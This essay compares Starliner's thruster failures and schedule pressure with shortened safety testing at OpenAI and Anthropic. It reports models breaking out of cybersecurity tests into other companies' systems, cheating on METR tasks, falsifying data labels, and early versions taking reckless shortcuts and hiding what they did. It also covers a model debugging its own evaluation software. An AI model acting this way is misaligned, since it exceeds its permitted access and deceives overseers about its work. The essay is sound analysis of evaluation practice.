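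Engineers in this position can test the part at the higher temperature, change the design to keep it cooler, or ask managers to accept the risk. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight. The investigators objected that it did so "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues" and that this misrepresented how serious the problem was.

Starliner's spare thrusters made the risk look smaller than it was, because heat can affect several neighbouring thrusters at once. If each thruster had a 1 in 100 chance of failing and the failures were independent, two particular thrusters would both fail on only 1 flight in 10,000. Shared heat makes a double failure more likely, so a spare is much less useful when it sits in the same hot compartment as the thruster it would replace.

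### Always a few months from launch

By the time Starliner carried a crew, NASA and Boeing had scheduled more than thirty launch attempts. In his letter, Isaacman blamed these attempts for "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue". The investigators found that in the five years before the crewed flight, the programme spent 41 months, or about two-thirds of the time, within six months of a scheduled launch date.

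Five years is long enough to redesign a valve or retest a thruster at higher temperatures, but a team that expects to launch within six months is unlikely to start work that takes a year. The investigators wrote in their executive summary, quoted in SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026), that being so close to launch for years had "dictated a restrictive risk reduction initiative" and caused stress, fatigue and a loss of trust.

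Starliner's managers moved their launch date repeatedly, but seldom far enough to make room for longer work. AI developers can also move their dates, which makes them more like Starliner than Mars '98, whose managers could not. A delay of a week or two gives evaluators time to finish tests they have already started, but not to build a new one.

On 6 May 2024, a faulty valve on the rocket stopped a countdown to Starliner's crewed launch with the astronauts already on board. While the rocket's maker was replacing the valve, Boeing found a helium leak in Starliner's service module. NASA then kept postponing the launch by several days to study the leak, which The Space Review called a "schedule dance".

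Engineers also discovered during these preparations that the propulsion system did not meet a basic safety requirement. Starliner was supposed to be able to make its deorbit burn, the engine firing that brings it back to Earth, even after any two failures. The design had not allowed for this since early in development. Engineers could in principle have found the flaw years earlier, without a flight or any hardware, by checking the design against the requirement.

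### The crewed flight

Starliner launched on 5 June 2024 with NASA astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams on board. They expected to stay in space for eight to 14 days.

The service module carries its 28 small thrusters in four compartments called doghouses, seven in each, according to Spaceflight Now's *Further delays of Starliner’s next flight mark anniversary of its first crewed Space Station docking* (2025). Five of the thrusters shut down as the capsule approached the station the next day. Starliner could no longer move forward and had less control over which way it pointed. Wilmore had to fly it by hand. Controllers on the ground recovered four of the failed thrusters, and the capsule docked.

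The investigators praised the decision to continue. Backing away for another attempt, or returning to Earth at once, could have made the thruster problems worse and put the crew in more danger.

Emily B (2026), in *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028*, points out that the software stopped using the thrusters because the pressure in their combustion chambers had gone outside its limits, not because they had physically broken. The pressure fell because too little oxidizer was reaching the chambers, which the investigators traced mainly to heat.

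A thruster warms up each time it fires, and the guidance system was commanding many short firings. In a hot thruster, some of the oxidizer turns to vapour on its way to the chamber, so less of it arrives. A small rod called the poppet opens and closes the oxidizer valve, and heat can make its Teflon seal swell and bulge out of place, which narrows the passage. A defect in the valve's design and manufacture made this more likely because the poppet did not hold the seal firmly enough. The narrower passage makes more of the oxidizer boil, so the two effects reinforce each other.

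The spacecraft also leaked helium, the gas that pushes propellant towards the thrusters. Seven of the service module's eight helium manifolds (branching sets of pipes) leaked during the mission, most likely because the oxidizer damaged their seals, which were made of an unsuitable material and fitted too loosely.

Both problems involve ordinary questions about materials, such as whether a seal survives contact with the oxidizer and whether it keeps its shape when hot. Engineers can investigate these questions on the ground if they reproduce the right temperatures, firing patterns and exposure times. The investigators concluded, among other things, that qualification tests should match mission conditions more closely and that Starliner should record sensor data more often, because the existing rate made faults harder to diagnose.

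### Bringing the capsule back empty

NASA and Boeing now had to decide whether Wilmore and Williams could safely return in the same spacecraft. Engineers at the White Sands Test Facility in New Mexico fired a Starliner thruster under conditions like those of the approach to the station (NASA, 2024), but only after the spacecraft had flown with people on board.

In a NASA statement, Steve Stich, who managed the Commercial Crew Program, said "we are letting the data drive our decision making". Boeing said in early August that it remained confident Starliner could bring the crew home safely.

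The investigators later interviewed 66 people, from line engineers to senior managers, who described a much less orderly process. Technical teams said they had too little time to study the data before meetings. The meetings had no published agenda, and people felt they had to attend all of them in case they missed the decision on how the crew would return. Several interviewees brought up unprofessional behaviour without being asked. One recalled yelling, and another called it "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in".

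The most serious objection, raised by some interviewees, was that NASA had to show the spacecraft was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. This burden of proof matters most when the evidence is incomplete. Engineers could not yet reliably predict how the thrusters would behave on the way home. That uncertainty favours flying if someone must prove the danger to stop the flight, but favours staying if someone must first prove the capsule safe.

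Interviewees also complained that some managers at Boeing and in the Commercial Crew Program presented data too optimistically, and a few interviewees took this for lobbying. One compared arguing the other side to "pushing a rock uphill". NASA engineers outside the programme felt shut out of important decisions, and people inside it felt overwhelmed by outside advice. Wilmore and Williams pressed for more data, more tests and more involvement from NASA's leaders.

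These are recollections from anonymous witnesses, who may remember their doubts as firmer than they were. The doubters prevailed in August 2024, when NASA decided to bring Starliner back without a crew. The capsule landed in New Mexico late in the evening of 6 September, local time. Wilmore and Williams returned on a SpaceX Dragon in March 2025, after more than nine months in space.

The capsule landed safely, so it would probably have brought the astronauts home alive. But a different kind of thruster, on the crew capsule itself, failed during the descent. That left only one thruster to control the capsule's rotation in one direction, and the investigators concluded that a crew would have died if it had failed too. Nobody had predicted this fault during the summer's debate, which had concentrated on the service module. The failure supports the people who argued that they didn't understand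 the spacecraft well enough to put a crew in it.

The leading theory is that leftover propellant reacted with carbon dioxide to form an acid that corroded the thruster. The same capsule had flown in 2019, and Boeing now plans to flush these thrusters immediately after each landing. If the theory is right, the fault came from reusing the capsule, and a test of new thrusters would not have revealed it.

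### Which findings are causes

Accident investigators usually distinguish the direct cause of a fault, which immediately produced it, from its root causes and contributing factors. A root cause is an underlying problem without which the fault would not have occurred, and a contributing factor made it more likely or more serious. The Starliner investigators named three root causes, all organisational. Spaceflight Now's *NASA Boeing committed to Starliner 1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026) lists them as NASA's hands-off contract, Boeing's weak systems engineering and supervision of subcontractors, and a culture in the Commercial Crew Program that put its providers' success ahead of technical rigour.

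The report named organisational root causes, but when NASA published it, Aerospace America noted that the physical root cause of the thruster failures was still unknown. The executive summary gave only the "most probable" explanations, in lists that mixed direct causes with contributing factors. The list for the service module thrusters contained vaporised oxidizer, swollen seals and the demand for frequent firing, without indicating how much each had mattered. By October 2026, Emily B was describing the vaporised oxidizer and swollen seals as the physical cause that engineers had settled on.

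Of the three root causes, the one at Boeing has the most direct support. Boeing's engineering left gaps in the hardware's qualification, the thrusters ran outside the range in which tests had shown them to work, and the probable physical faults are the kind that excessive heat produces. Each of these findings can be checked against temperatures, test records and hardware.

The hands-off contract may have let Boeing's gaps go unnoticed, but it can't have been enough to cause them, because SpaceX also had a fixed-price contract under the same programme. NASA certified SpaceX's Crew Dragon in 2020, and the spacecraft had completed 12 crewed missions for the agency by June 2026. The auditors found that NASA trusted Boeing's long experience too much, which may help explain the difference.

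The evidence for the third root cause comes largely from witnesses, who routinely told investigators they believed that the programme's managers "could only succeed if Starliner launched". NASA needed Starliner to have two spacecraft, so stopping it would have meant giving up one of the programme's main aims. In February 2026, NASA acknowledged that this aim had influenced engineering and operational decisions, "especially during and immediately after the mission". That timing makes it a better explanation for the argument over the crew's return, and for NASA's delay in classifying the flight as a Type A mishap, than for the thermal tests that were missing before 2019.

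The investigators treated schedule pressure as a condition that wore people down and limited what they tried to fix, not as one of the three root causes. Their summary connects it with the whole effort to reduce risk rather than with a single cancelled test like the impact test on Deep Space 2. Starliner is therefore stronger evidence than the Mars missions that repeated deadlines can leave a known problem unsolved for years, but weaker evidence that a deadline removes tests directly.

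### Boeing's reply and the next flight

Boeing did not dispute the findings. In a statement the day the report came out, it thanked NASA for the investigation and said it had made "substantial progress on corrective actions" and "driven significant cultural changes" in the 18 months since the flight. The company also remained committed to NASA's aim of having two providers. NASASpaceflight observed that the statement did not address the criticism of leadership.

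The report contains 61 recommendations. Isaacman promised that NASA would not fly another crew on Starliner until engineers had understood and corrected the technical causes and fully qualified the propulsion system. He said he wanted to avoid "establishing endless target launch dates that we were unable to meet". At the time, NASA aimed to launch Starliner-1, an uncrewed cargo flight, in April 2026.

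That date passed as well. *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* (2026) quotes the June audit, which found that the helium leaks and propulsion failures were still unresolved in March. That month, Kent Rominger of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts that advises NASA, said engineers had closed 22 of the 28 anomalies from the crewed flight. Overheating in the doghouses still prevented a launch. NASA and Boeing had set up a team to ensure that the propulsion system had a complete qualification plan before the next flight.

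NASA's current plan, announced on 28 September, is to fly Starliner-1 without a crew in December 2026 or January 2027 and Starliner-2 with astronauts in 2028, according to Xinhua's *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner* (2026). As of early December, Starliner-1 was due to launch no earlier than January.

Boeing has added barriers to keep outside heat away from the thrusters. It has also added metal parts called thermal shunts to carry heat out of the thrusters, and changed the software so that they fire less often. Emily B reports that thrusters ran about 100 °F (56 °C) cooler in ground tests of the new design. Boeing has replaced the helium seals with slightly larger ones made of a different material.

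Starliner-1, which will fly without people on board, will test how well the cooling works in orbit and supply data that engineers need to finish qualifying the propulsion system. NASA did not have this evidence in 2024. The capsule will not have the redesigned thruster valve, because NASA and Boeing will complete that change only after the flight. Boeing also plans to install new crew-capsule thrusters and batteries and to modify the parachutes before Starliner-2.

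The spacecraft that carries the next crew will therefore differ from the one that flies this winter. Unless NASA adds another uncrewed mission, the new valve will first fly with astronauts aboard, and its safety will depend on how closely ground tests reproduce the heat and firing patterns of a real approach to the station. NASA has limited time to add such a mission because it plans to retire the station in 2030.

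## What is reported about shortened safety testing at AI developers

Starliner's investigators could interview the people involved and check their memories against test records and hardware. Outsiders know much less about testing at AI developers. They rely on staff who talk to journalists anonymously, remarks by third-party evaluators, and what the developers choose to publish. These sources show that some tests have been very short, but they seldom include which tests a developer would have run with more time.

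### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI has confirmed that it shortened safety testing for one model, GPT-4o, which it was preparing for ChatGPT in the spring of 2024. The model was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. The year before, OpenAI had promised the White House that it would rigorously test new versions of its technology. The Washington Post later described the GPT-4o tests in a story that the Sun Journal also carried, based on accounts from three people familiar with the matter. They asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation.

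Three people told the Post that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry through the new tests to meet the May launch date that OpenAI's leaders had set. Testers compressed the evaluations into one week, although employees complained. Before the testing began, OpenAI had invited its staff to a party celebrating the model. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said.

OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She said OpenAI had tested the model extensively, both internally and externally, and had held back some multimedia features for more safety work. A representative of the team that ran the tests, who also spoke to the Post anonymously, confirmed that the evaluations took one week. He said this was enough time to complete them but admitted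 that the timing had been "squeezed". He said OpenAI was rethinking its approach, and Held promised more time in future.

Both sides therefore agree that the tests took a week but disagree about whether that was enough. The representative's account of the preparations supports the company. His team held dry runs in the weeks before the launch and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that testing could start as soon as the model was ready. In April he had also agreed with OpenAI's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

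Mars '98 had no such fallback. A fallback lets a company keep its release date without releasing a model that has failed its tests, but only if the testers find the problem in time and someone can work out what it means. The team warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises the company's leaders, that it would have limited time for its analysis.

Employees expected GPT-4o to pass its safety tests, which may be why the people who set the release date thought a week of testing was acceptable. That expectation is also a reason for caution, because testers may be slower to believe a bad result when they expect a pass and their colleagues have already planned the launch party.

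Two former employees criticised OpenAI under their own names. Jan Leike, who had helped lead its research on the long-term dangers of AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer who had left in February, three months before the launch, described an earlier pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date.

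### The Financial Times report of April 2025

Eleven months after GPT-4o came out, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's testing had become shorter and less thorough, citing eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate new models. At the time, it was about to release o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers.

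GPT-4 went through six months of testing before OpenAI released it in 2023. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that some testers now had less than a week. It quoted a current tester who called this "reckless" and thought the company should be getting more cautious.

EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*, an online compilation, used these figures to report a reduction of more than 95 percent in testing time. The arithmetic is right, but the two periods may not be comparable. Six months was the length of all of GPT-4's testing, while the days were the time particular testers had, which can be short even when testing as a whole is long. If the periods are comparable, most of the reduction had already happened by May 2024, when OpenAI's own team tested GPT-4o in a week.

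The newspaper's sources also complained about what OpenAI tested, which may matter more than how long the testing took. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes two of these complaints.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on specialised material. Someone who wanted help with a biological weapon might fine-tune a model on virology, so a developer can do the same first to find out how dangerous the model could become. These tests require custom data, computing time and outside experts. OpenAI had committed to running them, but according to the Financial Times it had done so only on older and less capable models. Its safety report for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, included a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o and none for newer models.

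The other complaint was that OpenAI ran safety tests on checkpoints and then released a later version. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

Outsiders can't verify whether OpenAI is right about its own checkpoints without testing both versions. Anthropic's results give some reason for doubt. When it evaluated several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 during training, some did better on tests related to weapons and others on cybersecurity or working autonomously. Those versions came from throughout training, so they probably differed more than two late checkpoints would. Because the results varied, Anthropic counted the highest score that any version achieved. This is a cautious way to measure dangerous abilities, though it can't detect an ability that a model gains after the last test.

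Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, defended the shorter schedule, saying that automated tests had made the company more efficient and that it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no agreed standard required fine-tuning tests.

The argument about automation is reasonable. A developer can run thousands of test questions at once on many computers, so a test that took people weeks in 2022 might take an afternoon now. But automation saves less time when experts have to probe a model by hand or design a new experiment after a strange result.

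### What outside evaluators wrote

OpenAI released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, within days of the article. According to OpenAI's system card for the two models, the outside evaluator METR spent 15 days testing earlier checkpoints. METR is a non-profit that measures how well AI models can carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI also shared some internal results with METR and helped interpret METR's findings.

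In its published account, quoted by Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR wrote that it had tested o3 "in a relatively short time" and had used only simple scaffolds, the programs that let a model use tools and work through a task in steps. It expected that o3 could do better with more effort from the testers.

TechCrunch, which had reported METR's remark, later clarified that METR did not mean it had less time than for o1, OpenAI's previous major reasoning model. Some readers had taken the remark as evidence that METR's time was shrinking. All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model* reproduces the correction. METR probably had less time for another model that year, GPT-4.5. It received an earlier checkpoint of that model one week before OpenAI released it in February 2025.

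Fifteen days is also longer than the "less than a week" in the press reports. Both figures can be true, since the Financial Times described several groups of testers and METR was only one.

#### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 is unusually specific about outside testing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, spent three working days testing whether an early version would sabotage AI safety research if a company used it for that work. AISI found no sabotage in its tasks and later confirmed that its conclusions also seemed to hold for the final model. It noted that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

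Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and hidden goals, received one checkpoint on 24 January and another on 26 January. Anthropic had published the card by 6 February, when it was already making corrections, so Apollo had at most 13 days before publication. In its first tests, Apollo saw no extreme misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's intentions without substantial new experiments, which would take significant time. It therefore gave no formal assessment and asked readers not to count its work as evidence for or against the model.

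Apollo Research had access to the model and had run some tests, but it didn't have time to devise better ones, which is work that automation can't shorten. Anthropic released the model anyway, relying on its own evaluations and those of other testers.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of system cards, had criticised OpenAI for short evaluation periods. In *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* (2026), he extended the criticism to Anthropic. He wrote that its models now came a month or two apart and that outside testers had only days, which was "not enough time". He objected to the process rather than the model, and expected that he would have been comfortable with the release if the testing had been adequate.

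#### Two OpenAI models in 2026

Outside testers can also have enough time to test an earlier version but not the final one. AISI could not properly test the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards before OpenAI released the model in April 2026, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the problem at issue and confirmed the result in its own campaign with outside red-teamers. It said the final safeguards blocked every verified high-severity cybersecurity jailbreak. Transformer objected that the public had only OpenAI's word for this.

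METR had much better access to GPT-5.6 Sol two months later. OpenAI gave it the final checkpoint and the model's raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while working out an answer. OpenAI also provided a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards, and answered a questionnaire about risk. METR (2026) lists all of this in its summary but doesn't give the number of days METR had.

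METR still could not measure the model reliably. It tried to estimate the length of tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take a skilled person. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. A few extra days of the same tests would probably not have helped, because METR's difficulty was in interpreting the results.

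The table lists the testing periods for these OpenAI and Anthropic models. The GPT-4o row is for testing by OpenAI's own team, and the other rows are for testing by outsiders.

| Model | Tester | Time | What the tester had |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI's own team | One week, as reported in the Sun Journal | The new model, with an earlier tested version in reserve |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | Access one week before release, according to METR | An earlier checkpoint |
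| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, according to OpenAI | Earlier checkpoints and some of OpenAI's results |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | Three working days, according to Anthropic | An early version |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | At most 13 days, from the dates given by Anthropic | Two checkpoints |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | No number of days in the summary by METR | The final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought |

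The periods are not strictly comparable because they measure different things: three working days of testing, 15 days from start to finish, and a week between access and release. METR's two figures for OpenAI models rose between February and April 2025, but two figures are too few to show a trend.

Most of the outside testers in the table had to work on a version from before the end of training, because the final version exists only briefly before release. Starting early gives testers more days, but the model may still change after they test it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outsiders often tested the final checkpoint shortly before release. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside developers throughout training, and it has a stake in this because it is becoming such an evaluator itself.

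Some outside evaluators now have access for much longer periods. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI.

#### Reports that came late or not at all

A developer that is short of time can also delay publishing its safety reports. Anthropic had promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Such a report assesses whether a model might secretly undermine its developer's work, and what would stop it. Anthropic made the promise because its ability tests no longer clearly showed how much AI research its models could do alone. It prepared the report for Opus 4.6 before the launch but published it afterwards, on 10 February.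 Anthropic's decision-makers may have had the analysis before the launch, but customers and outside critics did not.

The EA Crux Project also lists GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025, as having no technical safety report, and cites a statement by the company. Without a report, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI ran safety tests on the model, or for how long.

### A model that helped debug its own tests

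Anthropic has made the clearest written admission of time pressure. In the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, it disclosed that its staff had used the model extensively, through the company's coding agent Claude Code, to debug the software for the model's own evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure".

An evaluation needs software that gives the model a task, lets it use tools, records what it does and calculates a score. This software has bugs like any other. For example, a program might stop each task after an hour and mistakenly record every unfinished task as a failure. Whoever fixes the bug has to decide how to count those tasks, and that decision changes the score, so a model that fixes the bug during its own evaluation influences its own result.

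Anthropic described the danger similarly, saying that a misaligned model could tamper with the tools meant to reveal its abilities. An honest mistake could also do damage, as happened with Boeing's inaccurate emulator for Starliner.

Anthropic gave two reasons for thinking the risk was small in this case. It believed its current training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous and coherent goals of its own, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is partly circular, because some of the evidence behind it may have come through software the model had helped to repair. AISI's independent check, which used its own set of tasks, also found no sabotage, but it lasted only three working days.

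The company warned that if "development timelines remain compressed", its teams might accept code changes they don't fully understand. It said it was monitoring this risk and developing ways to reduce it.

The opinion essay *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* compares shortened safety testing with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the seals of the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights, and managers came to accept it because no flight had yet failed. Sociologists call this the normalization of deviance. The essay argues that AI developers do the same when they document a weakness in their testing and then release the model.

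The comparison is fair as a warning but goes beyond the evidence. The essay asserts that nobody independently checked the software the model had worked on, but Anthropic's passage neither mentions such a check nor rules one out. A single disclosure also can't show a gradual decline, which would require knowing how often Anthropic had done this before and whether it had become less careful.

In the same card, Anthropic called its safety evaluation of Opus 4.6 the most comprehensive it had yet attempted. If that is right, the staff were short of time partly because they were running more tests than before without a matching increase in time, which a count of testing days alone would not show.

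### Why a movable date feels fixed

Mars '98 had to launch when the planets were in the right positions. No comparable constraint stops an AI developer from waiting another month, and OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August 2026 over fears that hackers would misuse it. Yet the people who test models often describe their deadlines as if they were fixed.

Safety testing gets shortened partly because testers can't finish until the model is ready, which leaves them only the time between then and the launch. OpenAI's leaders had chosen GPT-4o's launch date before the testers had the model, so any delay in training shortened the testing period, just as a late part did on a spacecraft with no spare time in its schedule. The company had also begun to arrange staff and celebrations around the date. The launch could still have been delayed, but someone would have had to ask for a delay and explain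 why.

#### Rivals

Sources told the Financial Times that OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. Investing.com also named Chinese competitors such as DeepSeek. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the Financial Times that the companies were "all in a rush".

The pace has since increased. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models within about a week in early September 2026. If a company waits during such a week, customers and journalists may compare its old model with three new ones. The paper also reports that the published evidence is hard to compare, because developers often run different tests, or the same test with different settings. Customers can easily see which model came out first, but not which one its developer tested more thoroughly. Careful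 testing therefore earns a company less than it costs, at least until something goes wrong.

In summer 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of cybersecurity tests and into other companies' systems. Helen Toner, who leads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, blamed the incidents on the companies being in too much of a hurry "to do things well", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026). Toner knows OpenAI from having sat on its board until 2023, but she left after supporting an attempt to remove its chief executive. She was also interpreting the incidents as an outsider, not reporting how long anyone had spent on a particular test.

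Staff at the companies seem to think no single developer can escape the competitive pressure. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to find a way to slow development if it became too fast. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. A company that delays a release by a month may lose customers to the others, but none would fall behind if they all waited.

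#### Money and short gaps between models

A developer pays to train a model before the model earns anything, so each extra week of testing delays income. Investors add to the pressure to release quickly. At the time of the Financial Times report, OpenAI had just raised $40 billion at a $300 billion valuation, which its backers could justify only by expecting very rapid growth.

Delaying a release shortens a model's time as its company's newest by a larger share when the next model is close behind. OpenAI published its card for Astra on 3 September 2026, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November, 75 days later. If Astra had come out four weeks later and its successor on time, Astra would have lost more than a third of its time as the newest model. At Anthropic, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 is dated 22 September, within about three weeks of the release of Claude Fable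 5.1.

Such short gaps between releases also limit what evaluators can do. According to the essay on the Apollo programme, the European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers recommends at least 20 working days for outside evaluation. The essay proposes a legal minimum of 60, which is 12 weeks, or 84 calendar days. A team that spent that long on each model, one after another, would still have been testing Astra when GPT-6.2 came out. To keep up, it would need more staff or have to skip some models.

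Frequent releases can also be an argument for shorter tests, because much of the earlier evidence may still apply if a new model differs only a little from the last one. NASA similarly qualifies a design once and then runs fewer tests on each unit. But NASA's engineers know what has changed between two units of the same design, while a developer that trains a model further may have to test it again to find out what changed.

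#### Use before release

Release dates also matter less now because developers use new models internally before releasing them. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". He suggested that missing safeguards and too little red-teaming might have contributed to that summer's incidents, though Gioino (2026) notes in *'We can't trust them completely'* that Chan did not point to a specific case. OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that they switched off their usual safeguards during the tests in question.

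Internal use has no public launch date, so customers and rivals don't push for it directly. Companies have their own incentive, because a better coding agent helps their engineers from the first day they have it. A longer testing period before public release would not reduce the risk from internal use if staff were already using the model.

### Weighing the testimony

The most specific accounts of hurried testing come from anonymous sources. Named critics such as Leike, Saunders and Toner have described general habits rather than how many days a given test took. The anonymous accounts of GPT-4o deserve the most trust because OpenAI's representative confirmed that testing took a week. The Financial Times had more sources, but OpenAI disputed their conclusion and did not publish a schedule that would settle the matter.

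People who were satisfied with the testing also have little reason to contact a reporter. Eight unhappy people can establish that something happened, but not how common it was. Most of the testimony concerns OpenAI, which could mean either that the company tests less than Google, Meta or xAI, or that more of its former employees are willing to talk.

Evaluators give their names and sometimes their dates, but they depend on the developer for access. METR disclosed in its summary on GPT-5.6 Sol that it had signed a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, and it understood the review as a check for confidential information, but OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat its evaluation as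 formal oversight.

Longer tests would also achieve little if developers ignored the results. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 outside evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. It identified 179 findings of significant risk and found no specific and proportionate public response from the company to 154 of them (86 percent). Companies may have fixed some of these problems without announcing it or crediting the evaluator, so the true share without a response is probably lower.

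JPL's review board could list what the Mars '98 project should have verified and judge how well the project did it, because the board had the project's records. To do the same for an AI release, an investigator would need to know which tests the developer planned, which ones it dropped or shortened, and when each tester received each version of the model.

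## What a shortened test fails to find

The length of a test matters because some faults take time to appear. A one-week test will catch a fault that shows up in the first hour as reliably as a six-month test, but it will miss slower faults. How many it misses depends on how testers look for them.

### What one week of testing finds

As an illustration, with numbers not taken from any real spacecraft or AI system, suppose a team takes eight weeks on average to find a certain kind of fault and is equally likely to find it in any week while it remains hidden. The chance of finding it within *t* weeks is then 1 − *e*^(−*t*/8). The team would find about 12 percent of such faults in one week and about 96 percent in twenty-six weeks. If a system starts with ten of them, on average about nine remain after one week and fewer than one after twenty-six.

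The early weeks of a test add the most to the chance of finding a fault. Extending a test from one week to four raises that chance from 12 to 39 percent, while extending it from 23 weeks to 26 adds less than two percentage points.

Extra testers can make up for lost weeks if the work can be done in parallel. Eight teams searching independently for one week would find about 63 percent of the faults, as many as one team would find in eight weeks. But some work can't start until other work has finished. The last column of the table covers the case where the teams need three weeks to build a new test before they can begin searching.

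| Time available | One team | Eight teams | Eight teams that must first build the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 12% | 63% | 0% |
| 4 weeks | 39% | 98% | 63% |
| 8 weeks | 63% | Over 99% | 99% |
| 26 weeks | 96% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

This model fits spacecraft software poorly. Such software normally behaves the same way when it receives the same inputs at the same times, so a test will find a fault almost at once if it recreates the right conditions and will never find it otherwise. Repeating Mars Polar Lander's miswired test with the correct wiring would probably have exposed the lander's fault within a few tries, and Starliner's clock error would have appeared in the first run that continued past separation. Schedule pressure harms a spacecraft program when it causes a particular test to be dropped or left in the wrong configuration.

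A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer a prompt harmlessly a thousand times and harmfully the next time. Testers therefore need many attempts to see rare behaviour. OpenAI reports that its Astra model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task given by Apollo Research. At that rate, 100 runs would have had about a 16 percent chance of showing at least one case, and 1,000 runs about an 82 percent chance. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, so a handful of runs would probably have been enough to reveal the behaviour.

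### How far automation can replace time

When the press reported in 2025 that OpenAI had shortened its testing, the company replied that automation had made the work more efficient. In the model above, automation amounts to adding teams. Apollo's experiment supports OpenAI on this point. Apollo had only three days with Astra but still completed 10,000 runs of one task, plus 20,000 more in which the prompt explained the harm that false labels would cause. Astra falsified nothing in those 20,000 runs.

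Developers can also automate the search for jailbreaks. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated red-teaming of Astra took computing equivalent to 200,000 hours, or almost 23 years, on a single A100, a common AI chip. A developer with 1,200 of these chips could do the same computing in a week. The searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write attacks, and OpenAI added protections against them.

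Evaluators can use AI models to review test results. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning that caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not doing badly on purpose.

Deciding what to test is harder to automate. METR recently asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites an article in MIT Technology Review. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

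Anthropic has tried something close to testing with many teams and little time. Before it let most staff use Claude Mythos Preview as a coding agent, it held the model back for 24 hours while specialists ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. They ran automated audits, replayed a week of coding requests from inside the company, and tried to get the model to steal its own weights, the numbers that make it up. They found some real problems, including a tendency to invent steps it had not completed, but they saw no sign of coherent harmful goals and recommended going ahead.

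The worst behaviour appeared only later, when staff used the model for their own work. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions. These versions took reckless shortcuts, forced their way past technical obstacles and at times tried to hide what they had done.

Anthropic attributed the test's gaps to more than a lack of time. Its automated auditor could not convincingly imitate very long working sessions, and many of the worst behaviours were too rare to appear without a large number of runs. More computing would have helped with the rare behaviours, but it would not have made the simulated sessions more realistic. The small group of testers also used the model in fewer ways than the whole company later did, and the 24-hour limit led them to concentrate on blatant failures. Anthropic still thought the exercise worthwhile and planned to repeat it,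 with practice runs on earlier versions so that the tests would work when needed.

The developers' reply is therefore strong for tests that already exist, can run in parallel and resemble real use. Such tests miss four kinds of fault.

### Abilities that testers have not drawn out

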